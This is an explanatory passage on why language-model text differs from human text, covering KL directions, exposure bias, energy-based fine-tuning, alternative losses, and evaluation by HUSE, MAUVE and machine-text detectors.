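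Huang and colleagues also describe other training methods by the distribution each one moves the model towards. Fine-tuning on example answers moves it towards those answers, and distillation moves it towards a teacher model. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers moves it towards its own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by drawing a diagram 10% of the time, and both methods always work. The target distribution keeps the 90 to 10 split even if people prefer diagrams. Nothing in this training moves the model towards human text, and random errors in the updates tend to narrow the target over time.

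Maximum likelihood training would bring a model arbitrarily close to the human distribution if it had unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimization. GPT-2's incoherent samples show that real training falls short of this, so the choice of loss determines which errors remain.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence has a direction. The version above, called forward KL, averages over human texts. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the model's texts:

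$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

To see how much the direction matters, suppose a prompt has three possible continuations. Two are good and each make up 49% of the human data, and the third is gibberish that makes up the other 2%.

| | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Gibberish | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
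| Model A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.27 |

Model A nearly always gives one good answer and almost never gives the other. Under forward KL, the nearly missing answer adds $0.49\ln(0.49/0.01)=1.91$ to model A's divergence, and the other two answers change the total only slightly. Model B keeps both good answers but writes gibberish half the time, which adds $0.5\ln(0.5/0.02)=1.61$ to its divergence under reverse KL. Model B is closer to human text by forward KL, and model A is closer by reverse KL. Maximum likelihood training minimizes forward KL, so it would favor model B despite the gibberish.

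Forward KL is infinite if a model gives zero probability to any text that people write, and reverse KL is infinite if a model gives any probability to text that people would never write. Both are zero for a perfect match, but no model achieves one in practice, so the choice between them matters.

The same asymmetry explains why perplexity hardly changes in the earlier example, where an otherwise perfect model gives 3% of its probability to nonsense tokens. The model's forward KL is about 0.03 per token. If people write such tokens one time in a million, its reverse KL is about 0.28, or about nine times as much.

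Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* by fitting a single bell curve to data with a large hump and a small one. Minimizing forward KL stretches the curve over both humps, putting a lot of probability in the gap between them, where there are no data. They suspect that degenerate text lies in similar gaps. A model trained to cover every odd text in its training data also gives probability to texts that nobody wrote.

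Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging over the model's texts is closer to how people evaluate a model, since they read samples from it and judge whether a person could have written them. But they also point out that a model could do well on such a test by writing the same few good texts every time. Reverse KL also requires the probability that people would write a given model text, which nobody knows, whereas forward KL needs only samples of human writing. In distillation, the teacher model's probabilities replace the unknown human ones, and a recent variant called on-policy distillation does minimize reverse KL, but it trains the model to match the teacher's text rather than human text.

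To compare forward and reverse KL, Zhang and colleagues built artificial languages in which each word depends only on the previous one, so they knew the true probabilities. They measured error with a symmetric measure related to KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. In a language with 1,000 words and frequencies taken from web text, the error was 0.081 after training with forward KL, 0.330 with reverse KL and 0.075 with a mixture of the two. Reverse KL training had to use an approximation to learn from random samples, which may explain part of its poor result. The mixture was only slightly better than forward KL in this language, but it was usually the best option in the others too.

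### How errors build up over a passage

It may seem that next-token training has a different target from matching whole passages, but the two agree. The KL divergence between distributions over passages is the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over beginnings that people wrote:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

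If every next-token prediction were exactly right, whole passages would also have the right probabilities.

Small errors cause problems because the formula weighs them only by how often people write each beginning, while a model generating text continues its own beginning. One odd word can produce a beginning unlike anything in the training data, where the model's predictions are less reliable, and this makes another odd word more likely. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

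A model can often generate very bad passages even when its average next-token loss is close to the minimum. Suppose a model writes perfect 500-token passages 60% of the time and gets stuck in a loop the other 40%. It gives every human passage 0.6 times the correct probability, so its loss on a passage is $-\ln 0.6=0.51$ above the minimum. That is only 0.001 per token, which raises perplexity by 0.1%. More generally, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that, in the worst case, a small average next-token error guarantees little about the long-run properties of the text a model generates.

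They then looked for such a failure in four real models by measuring entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word. If a model's text had the same distribution as human text, its entropy while continuing its own text would be about equal to its loss on human text, however long the passage. In all four models, the entropy was higher than that, and in the two whose entropy they tracked word by word, it rose with length. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human web text, and the corresponding number for its own long texts was 61.2. For an older LSTM network trained on news text, the two numbers were 58.3 and 93.1.

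This drift occurs when the model samples from its full distribution, and it makes the text incoherent. A loop is the opposite failure, with entropy close to zero. Nucleus sampling and similar methods counteract the drift, but they also remove words that people sometimes use.

Increasing model size has barely reduced the drift in ordinary prose. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested models with between 0.4 and 72 billion parameters, before any instruction tuning, by having them continue Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. On articles and stories, entropy rose at a similar rate in small and large models. On code, the larger models were moderately better.

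Cao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the long tail of rare words and ideas. A model has to give some probability to things it saw only once in training, and if it happens to write one of them, it has little experience of what should follow. In their simplified setting, with $m$ training tokens, the probability of writing such a token is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the Zipf coefficient. For the story collection, with a coefficient of 1.11, the exponent is −0.10, so reducing this probability tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. For code, with a coefficient of 1.5, a thousand times as much would do. The measured exponents, which relate the mismatch to model size, were near zero for text in the older model families, about −0.13 in the newer ones, and between −0.2 and −0.35 for code. With only three collections, the agreement could be partly a coincidence.

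Assistants can still write long, coherent answers because instruction tuning, like a lower temperature, reduces entropy and so hides the drift. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, both methods raised the model's loss on human text, which means that the model covered human writing less well. Some of the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy.

This trade-off can be avoided in principle. Braverman and colleagues showed that raising the probabilities of whole texts to a suitable power, then rescaling, corrects the entropy and also lowers the loss. The rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, which no computer can carry out. Cao and colleagues proved that a step-by-step version could run in reasonable time if another model could predict how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each candidate word. They consider their procedure impractical too, because it needs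 a separate predictor for every position and every word in the vocabulary.

### Energy-based fine-tuning

In March 2026, Jelassi and colleagues took a more practical approach to the same problem, called energy-based fine-tuning. The method has a trained model continue example texts, then compares its continuations with the real ones by general content and structure rather than token by token.

The model reads the beginning of an example, such as "The kids were excited because", and samples several continuations, each eight tokens long in the main experiments. A second network reads the beginning together with each continuation and converts the text into features, a long list of numbers. This network is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so the model can't improve its results by changing how the features are computed. The features are the network's internal activations a quarter,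 half and three quarters of the way through its layers. Jelassi and colleagues chose these depths because they expect the middle layers to represent meaning and structure, and the final layers to specialize in predicting the next token.

The loss is the squared gap between the average features of the model's continuations and those of human ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}=\mathbb{E}_c\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim Q}[\phi(c,\hat y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\phi(c,y)]\,\Big\|^2$$

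Here $c$ is a beginning, $\hat y$ a continuation by the model, $y$ a human continuation and $\phi$ the features. Most beginnings have only one known human continuation, so its features have to replace the human average. On average, this replacement raises the loss by a constant equal to the variation among human continuations, so it doesn't change what the model learns.

Reducing this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each of the $n$ sampled continuations gets the reward

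$$r_j=2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_i)$$

The product of two feature lists is large when the lists are similar. The alignment term, before the minus sign, therefore rewards a continuation for resembling the human one. The diversity term, after the minus sign, lowers the reward if the continuation resembles the model's other continuations.

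To see why both terms are necessary, suppose people complete "the cat sat on the" with "mat" 60% of the time and "rug" 40% of the time, while the model writes "mat" 90% of the time. Assume the product of two words' features is 1 if the words are the same and 0 if they differ. On average, "mat" gets a reward of $2\times0.6-2\times0.9=-0.6$, and "rug" gets $2\times0.4-2\times0.1=+0.6$. Training makes "rug" more likely until the model reaches 60 to 40, where both rewards are zero. With the alignment term alone, "mat" would always get a reward of 1.2 and "rug" 0.8, so the model would learn to write only "mat". A developer who prefers typical answers to varied ones can give the diversity term less weight.

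The human distribution always minimizes this loss, but other distributions may too. It is the only minimum if the features are rich enough that no two distributions have the same average features. If two human continuations have opposite features that average to zero, for example, a model could match that average with two different continuations whose features are also opposite. Jelassi and colleagues hope that their features are nearly rich enough. The features can't fully meet the condition, because there are at least $10^{32}$ possible eight-token continuations and only thousands of features. However, the full method can also include the ordinary next-token loss with a small weight. The human distribution is the only minimum of that loss, so in theory it is also the only minimum of the combined loss.

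The experiments used a modified reward that rescales the features to stop a few from dominating and normalizes only the alignment term. The guarantee for the simple loss doesn't automatically apply to this reward.

Jelassi and colleagues compared the method with supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum likelihood training on the example answers, and with reinforcement learning. For coding, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 problems with reference solutions, and the reinforcement learning reward was whether a program passed all its tests. For translation, they trained Llama-3.2-1B, and the reward was BLEU. COMET is another translation score that was not part of the reward. The loss columns give the average next-token loss on held-out reference answers, and lower is better. The rows marked "after fine-tuning" are for models that first had one round of supervised fine-tuning.

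| Method | Coding, solved in 1 try (%) | Coding, solved in 16 tries (%) | Coding loss | COMET | BLEU | Translation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 71.5 | 0.338 | 0.644 | 0.074 | 1.870 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.5 | 72.8 | 0.289 | 0.717 | 0.160 | 1.782 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.0 | 75.2 | 0.774 | 0.697 | 0.176 | 2.454 |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | 52.9 | 74.9 | 0.389 | 0.724 | 0.195 | 2.311 |
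| Energy-based | 51.0 | 77.1 | 0.207 | 0.725 | 0.182 | 1.670 |
| Energy-based after fine-tuning | 50.8 | 75.6 | 0.190 | 0.734 | 0.185 | 1.671 |

Energy-based fine-tuning did better than supervised fine-tuning in every column. It roughly matched reinforcement learning on the tasks, without using the test results. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning did better at coding in a single try and on BLEU, the score it had trained on. But reinforcement learning made the models much worse at predicting the reference answers, and without prior fine-tuning it more than doubled the coding loss.

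The energy-based method reached a lower next-token loss than supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on that loss. In coding, it did so even when the researchers left the next-token loss out of its training. They attribute this to rescaling the features, which makes the method approximate KL divergence over short passages when the model is already close to its target. On ordinary Python files, which have no tests to provide a reward, the two methods had almost the same loss (0.499 and 0.501), but the energy-based model solved 52.4% of the test problems in one try, compared with 46.7% for supervised fine-tuning.

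Features from a network with random weights were only modestly worse, and features from a much larger network were no better, so it isn't clear how much the method depends on features that capture meaning. The method is slower per update than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to generate text during training. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

This is only indirect evidence that the method reduces repetitive or bland prose. The gap in average features stayed smaller than with the other methods for passages much longer than eight tokens, which is consistent with the method reducing the build-up of errors. But code and translation allow far fewer acceptable answers than stories do, and the reported scores don't include loop rates, word frequencies or overlap between answers. The method also trains a model to match whatever examples it is given, so it moves the model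 towards human writing only if people wrote those examples.

### Using a second network as the judge

Energy-based fine-tuning revives the older idea of training a model on its own text by comparing that text with human writing. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tried to do this with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates text and a second learns to distinguish it from human text. The first network learns to generate text that the second mistakes for human writing. In principle, the second network could detect any difference, from repetitive loops to an unusual share of common words.

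A GAN trains a generator to produce samples that a second model, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. GANs worked well for images, where the generator can be trained using how a small change to a pixel would affect the discriminator's score. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so most text GANs used reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as the reward. This training was unstable, and the generators often ended up producing only a few kinds of sentence.

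Early studies missed this loss of variety because they scored only the quality of single texts. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this was, using a standard test in which a fixed network takes the place of human writers. The score is the average negative log probability that this network gives to a model's texts, so lower is better. A model trained with maximum likelihood scored 9.40, and the best of four published GANs scored 6.91. Lowering the maximum likelihood model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50. At a temperature close to zero, it scored 4.58, even though it wrote practically the same text every time.

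They then measured quality and variety together over a range of temperatures. The maximum likelihood models did at least as well as the GANs throughout, took less compute to train, and were easier to train. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reported a later GAN that narrowed the gap and scored slightly better on one combined measure, but the maximum likelihood model's text was still more varied by another measure.

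Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the GAN training meant to fix it. Energy-based fine-tuning avoids some of the problems of GAN training because the model that scores its text is frozen and the diversity term directly discourages writing the same thing every time.

### Changing the loss on human text

Another group of methods keeps training on human text and gives some tokens less weight. Ji and colleagues started from total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

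$$D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

In the earlier example with three continuations, it is 0.49 for model A and 0.48 for model B, so losing a good answer and writing gibberish count almost equally. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a model can ignore a few strange training texts at little cost. Calculating it requires the human probabilities, so Ji and colleagues derived an approximation, which multiplies the ordinary loss for each token by

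$$w=\frac{q}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives the token. With $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary training. For stories, the best $\gamma$ was about 0.00001. A token with a probability of 1% then keeps practically its full weight, and one with a probability of one in 100,000 keeps half. The model therefore learns less from words that it finds almost impossible, whether they are typing errors or a writer's boldest choices.

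In a test with artificial data, Ji and colleagues estimated exposure bias, the extra error that arises when a model continues its own text instead of text from the true source. It was 40.1% with ordinary training and 8.6% with their loss. Exposure bias can therefore fall sharply without training the model on its own text, at least in a small network trained on short image captions.

*MixCE* tries to combine the two directions of KL divergence. Because the human probabilities are unknown, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reverse part with a rough approximation that gives more weight to tokens the model already considers likely:

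$$w=\eta+(1-\eta)\,q$$

The mixing parameter $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\eta=1$ is ordinary training. The researchers justify strengthening a model's existing preferences, despite the apparent risk of loops, by noting that GPT-2 on average gives human text a higher probability than its own random samples. A moderate push towards likely text is therefore also a push towards human text. With $\eta=0$, the push is too strong and the text degenerates.

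*MixCE* fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles and used pure sampling. The MAUVE score, which compares a set of model texts with a set of human texts and is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.75 with ordinary training to 0.95. Perplexity worsened from 18.2 to 23.4. The ordinary model reached 0.96 with carefully tuned nucleus sampling, compared with 0.97 for the *MixCE* model, so much of the benefit was available without new training. Greedy decoding still produced loops.

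### Training for random choice and many answers

All these methods have to infer the human distribution from samples. In some tasks the prompt states the distribution, which makes success easy to check. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, although it can usually name a stated distribution and its parameters correctly. They trained it with reinforcement learning, using the reward

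$$A_i=2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the prompt assigns to the outcome and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the outcome's share among the model's other attempts. This is the same calculation as in the example with "mat" and "rug", except that the target probabilities are known. After training on various distributions, the model gave heads a probability of 4.1%. That is much better, but still about eight times too high.

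In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on numbers drawn from known distributions, using maximum likelihood and a closely related method. The models' error on new distributions fell by a median factor of two to four. The training also made most of the models give more varied answers when asked for a random city or animal, but many became worse at arithmetic. The training data didn't include people's choices, so the more varied answers may not match the ones people would give.

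Sorensen and colleagues did use such data, collecting more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including survey responses, individual preferences, poems and random draws. The model is given a task description and a series of answers in random order, and the loss is computed only on the answers. Since the model can't predict which answer comes next, it gets the lowest loss by matching its probabilities to the distribution of answers. This is forward KL again, applied to data with many answers to the same question. On multiple-choice tasks held out of training, the trained model had a lower loss than the original pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions usually had a higher loss than the pretrained models.

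In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write several candidate answers in one response, such as several possible diagnoses for a patient. The sets of answers were more varied and covered more of the possibilities than those from models trained to give a single answer. This helps a doctor who wants to see the alternatives, but the method doesn't require the model to produce each answer as often as people would.

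## How is the overall gap between model text and human text measured?

A model trained on human writing can make two kinds of error. It can produce text that people would not write, such as a phrase repeated in a loop. It can also leave out text that people would write, such as unusual phrasings or less obvious story endings. Several methods try to measure both errors together.

### What single measures miss

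Perplexity on human text mainly detects human text that the model is unlikely to produce. As the earlier example with nonsense tokens showed, it barely changes when the model also produces implausible text. It can also greatly exaggerate a small flaw. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that an otherwise perfect model would have infinite perplexity if it became unable to produce one sentence in the test set.

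Human raters, by contrast, can recognize an implausible text, but reading one text at a time doesn't show them what a model never writes.

A single statistic doesn't solve the problem either, because bad text can match the human value, as the trigram model's word frequencies did. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) deliberately generated such text. They drew the first 15% of each passage at random from the vocabulary, then chose the remaining tokens to bring its perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The passages' average perplexity was within 0.05 of the human value, while that of ordinary nucleus sampling differed from it by 1.5.

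### HUSE: guessing who wrote a text

Suppose a classifier is shown either a human text or a model text, with equal probability, and predicts which it is. The best possible classifier is right half the time if the two distributions are identical, and always right if they don't overlap. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use twice the best classifier's error rate as the ideal score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. This score equals one minus the total variation distance, so it counts both text the model produces too often and text it produces too rarely.

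The best classifier needs only the probability $P$ that people would write a given text and the probability $Q$ that the model would. Since the coin is fair, the chance that a person wrote the text is $P/(P+Q)$, so the classifier should guess "human" whenever $P$ is larger than $Q$. We can calculate $Q$ from the model, but we don't know $P$.

HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation, replaces the human probability $P$ with ratings. Twenty crowdworkers rate how typical each text is, and HUSE uses the average. For sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of each sentence's actual frequency. The classifier then represents each text by two numbers, its average rating and the model's log probability per word. It predicts the source of a text from the sources of its 16 nearest neighbors, and the HUSE score is twice the classifier's error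 rate.

Running the classifier again with only the ratings gives a quality score. The diversity score is one plus HUSE minus the quality score, so it falls when adding the model's probabilities helps the classifier. Hashimoto and colleagues calculated all three scores for models that wrote news headlines and replies to Reddit comments.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
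| Headlines | 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved the ratings but made the text easier to tell from human text overall, because the models stopped producing much of what people write. For example, a journalist wrote the headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office" for a story about an American football team dismissing its president. The model's own headline got the same typicality rating, but the model assigned the journalist's headline an extremely low probability.

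Holtzman and colleagues used HUSE to compare decoding methods for GPT-2 Large. Pure sampling scored 0.67, top-k sampling with $k=40$ scored 0.19, top-k with $k=640$ scored 0.94, and nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ scored 0.97. With 200 rated texts per method, the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

However, the high scores for top-k and nucleus sampling are for modified versions of these methods. When Holtzman and colleagues first applied HUSE to the standard versions, both scored almost 0, because they give most tokens a probability of zero. Even if people choose an excluded token only 2% of the time, fewer than 2% of 200-token human passages contain none. A classifier given the model's probabilities can therefore recognize nearly every human passage as one the model could not have generated. To get usable scores, the researchers mixed each truncated distribution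 with the original one, giving the original a weight of 0.1. For nucleus sampling, this adds at most about one excluded token per 200-token passage, so readers would notice little difference. But the near-zero scores were correct for the unmixed methods, which can't generate most long human passages.

A low HUSE score is strong evidence of a gap, but a high score doesn't rule one out, because a classifier with better information might still find differences. The method is also expensive because it needs many human ratings. Holtzman and colleagues collected 4,000 for each decoding method. HUSE can't be used on an assistant that returns text without probabilities.

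### MAUVE: comparing clusters of texts

MAUVE needs neither ratings nor the model's probabilities, only a set of human texts and a set of model texts. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 model texts for each setting they tested. The calculation works as follows:

1. A language model, by default GPT-2 Large, turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
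2. A clustering algorithm sorts all the embeddings, human and model together, into 500 groups.
3. Software counts what share of the human texts and what share of the model texts fall into each group. This gives two histograms, $P$ and $Q$.
4. It mixes the histograms in varying proportions, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1.
5. For each mixture, it measures how far the two histograms are from it by KL divergence and plots the point

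$$\Big(e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

6. The points form a curve, and the area under it is the MAUVE score.

The mixtures keep the KL divergences finite even if a group contains only human texts or only model texts. The first coordinate falls when the model writes implausible text, and the second falls when the model leaves out kinds of text that humans write. The constant $c$ only spreads the scores out. Pillutla and colleagues chose $c=5$ because it gives readable values for both good and bad text.

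Suppose there are only two groups. Human texts are split evenly between them, so $P=(0.5,0.5)$, while the model puts 90% of its texts in the first group, so $Q=(0.9,0.1)$. The equal mixture is $(0.7,0.3)$. The two divergences are

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|R)&=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3}\approx 0.116\\
D_{\text{KL}}(P\|R)&=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.3}\approx 0.087
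\end{aligned}
$$

Multiplying each by −5 and taking the exponential gives the point (0.56, 0.65). The curve approaches (0.16, 1) as the mixture moves towards the human histogram, and (1, 0.08) as it moves towards the model's. The area under the curve is about 0.67. If the histograms were identical, every point would be (1, 1) and the area would be 1.

For GPT-2 XL continuing web pages, greedy decoding scored 0.02, pure sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94. The passages with artificially matched perplexity scored 0.06. Scores also fell as the generated texts got longer, which is consistent with errors building up over a passage.

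To compare MAUVE with human judgments, Pillutla and colleagues used eight settings: four sizes of GPT-2, each with pure and nucleus sampling. Crowdworkers compared passages from pairs of settings, and a statistical model turned their choices into rankings of the settings. The table shows the rank correlation of several measures with those rankings.

| Measure | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
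|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Zipf coefficient | 0.833 | 0.524 | 0.690 |
| Perplexity of generated text | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.524 |

With eight settings, a correlation of 0.952 means that MAUVE's ranking matched the human ranking except that two pairs of adjacent settings were swapped. That is close agreement, but the test covered only eight versions of GPT-2, so it doesn't show whether MAUVE ranks other decoding methods correctly.

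### Objections to MAUVE

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) reported a case where MAUVE and human raters disagreed. The study used GPT-2 XL to compare two decoding methods that choose tokens without randomness. Contrastive search takes the five or six most probable next tokens and picks the one with the best balance between high probability and low similarity to earlier tokens. Contrastive decoding favors tokens that are much more probable under a large model than under a small one.

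| Texts | MAUVE, contrastive search | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | Raters choosing search (%) | Raters choosing decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.84 | 0.92 | 68.5 | 29.5 |
| Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.91 | 65.0 | 33.0 |
| Stories | 0.85 | 0.93 | 67.0 | 32.0 |

Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences. The four raters had to decide which text a person was more likely to have written, so their disagreement with MAUVE isn't only a matter of taste. However, MAUVE covered only the first 128 tokens of texts that could run to 256, so it may have missed later repetition. The raters also compared contrastive search only with contrastive decoding. Su and Xu infer that contrastive search also beats nucleus sampling, because raters in an earlier study preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling.

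The low MAUVE scores may also depend on the setup. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, tested the method on web pages with GPT-2 Large. There it scored 0.873, practically the same as nucleus sampling at 0.879. Another method, typical sampling, scored 0.50 in that test but between 0.86 and 0.91 in Su and Xu's, with the same parameter value. MAUVE scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. (Su co-wrote both studies and helped to develop contrastive search.)

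In the table, contrastive decoding has the best MAUVE score of any method Su and Xu tested, even though it always continues a given prompt the same way, while people would continue it in many different ways. MAUVE doesn't detect this difference when the model texts include only one continuation per prompt, because 5,000 different prompts produce a varied set anyway. Detecting it would require having the model continue each prompt several times and comparing those continuations separately.

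In another criticism, *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) concludes that MAUVE agrees well with human raters because of its clusters, which Pillutla and colleagues had introduced only as an approximation. Pimentel and colleagues calculated five divergences, including MAUVE's area under the curve, both from clusters and from the texts' estimated probabilities. Every divergence agreed better with the human judgments when calculated from clusters. Among the cluster-based versions, reverse KL and a symmetric relative of KL did slightly better than MAUVE's own area.

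MAUVE's clustering gives a poor approximation of the KL divergence between whole distributions, because it ignores all differences within a cluster. The full divergence is the divergence between the cluster shares plus the divergence within the clusters, and MAUVE drops the second part. In theory, MAUVE is 1 only if the model distribution equals the human one. In practice, with 500 fixed clusters, a model that had memorized one passage from each and produced it as often as human text falls in that cluster would also score 1.

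To find out what the clusters capture, Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human web texts with another 2,500 that they had altered. Shuffling the words or removing all common function words made the texts score as very different from the originals. Exchanging the first halves of texts had a smaller but noticeable effect, so the clusters reflect some coherence between sentences. But deleting every "a", "an" and "the" changed the scores very little, and less than cutting texts to a third of their length did. The texts without articles even scored as closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's texts, although any reader would notice the missing words at once. A developer who trained a model to raise its MAUVE score could therefore end up with one that writes ungrammatical text.

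Tests by Pillutla and colleagues partly address this criticism. They recalculated the scores with different numbers of clusters, two other ways of grouping the texts, and embeddings from another model, RoBERTa. The ranking of the settings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.99. The result doesn't depend on one set of clusters, though all of these versions could still be insensitive to missing articles. Pillutla and colleagues also treat measures of specific features, such as repetition, as separate from MAUVE. On that view, a developer should use MAUVE together with word counts, which would detect missing articles.

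### Measuring the gap with a detector

A more direct approach is to train a classifier to tell model text from human text and measure its accuracy. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference. The classifier can use any feature of the text, including missing articles. High accuracy shows that the two sets differ, but low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is bad. The result also depends heavily on the decoding settings.

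In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (October 2025), Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and used Llama-3.2-3B to generate a counterpart to each with 37 decoding settings. They tested two detectors that need no training, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which both rely on human text usually being harder for a language model to predict than machine text. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen model text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. The table also gives MTLD, the measure of vocabulary variety introduced earlier.

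| Setting | AUROC, Binoculars | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 28 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 70 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 103 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 428 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 685 |
| Human text | – | – | 95 |

A value of 0.5 indicates no detectable difference between model text and human text, so 0.02 indicates as large a gap as 0.98. At 0.02, Binoculars still separates the two almost perfectly but has the labels reversed, because text written at a temperature of 1.1 is more surprising than human text instead of less. Dubois and colleagues describe the drop from 0.99 to almost 0 as a collapse in detection, which is right for someone who wants to catch machine text with a fixed threshold. Adding a second threshold for very high scores would catch this text too.

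Even a value near 0.5 can be misleading. Fast-DetectGPT could hardly distinguish human text from model text generated with a mild repetition penalty, although the model text's lexical diversity, measured by MTLD, was more than four times the human value.

The researchers also trained a classifier based on RoBERTa. After training on texts generated at temperatures below 1, it was 95% accurate on such texts but only 63% accurate on texts generated at temperatures above 1. After training on a mixture of all the settings, it was at least 95% accurate on each, including top-k sampling with $k=1,000$, which was close to human text in MTLD and hardest for Binoculars to detect. A classifier can therefore distinguish model text from human text even when their vocabulary counts match.

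But some of that accuracy depended on the particular human texts in the study. When the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from a different source, the mixture-trained classifier's accuracy fell to 72%, even though the model texts were no more human-like than before. The classifier had partly learned the features of the human texts it was trained on, so it labeled some human writing from elsewhere as machine text.

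### Which human text to compare with

All of these methods measure the distance to a particular collection of human texts, so the choice of collection affects the result. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the reference doesn't have to be average human writing and could, for example, be writing by experts. The collection should match the model's task. If it consisted of recorded conversations, the methods would measure a large distance even for a model that wrote news exactly as people do.

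*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, May 2026) compared seven open models with human text separately for each of five registers, which are varieties of language suited to particular situations. The registers were spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news. The models came from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described the situation but included none of the corresponding human text. For a research paper, for example, the model got the abstract and had to write the introduction.

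For each text, software counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as past-tense verbs and nouns made from other words. The researchers then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the human and model texts:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,x')+\operatorname{avg}\,k(y,y')-2\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are human texts, $y$ and $y'$ are model texts, and each average runs over all pairs. The function $k$ measures how similar the features of two texts are, from 1 for identical features down towards 0. The result is zero when the average similarity is the same between two human texts, between two model texts, and between a human text and a model text. Like the loss in energy-based fine-tuning, this is a squared gap between average features, but linguists can interpret the 67 counts used to compute it.

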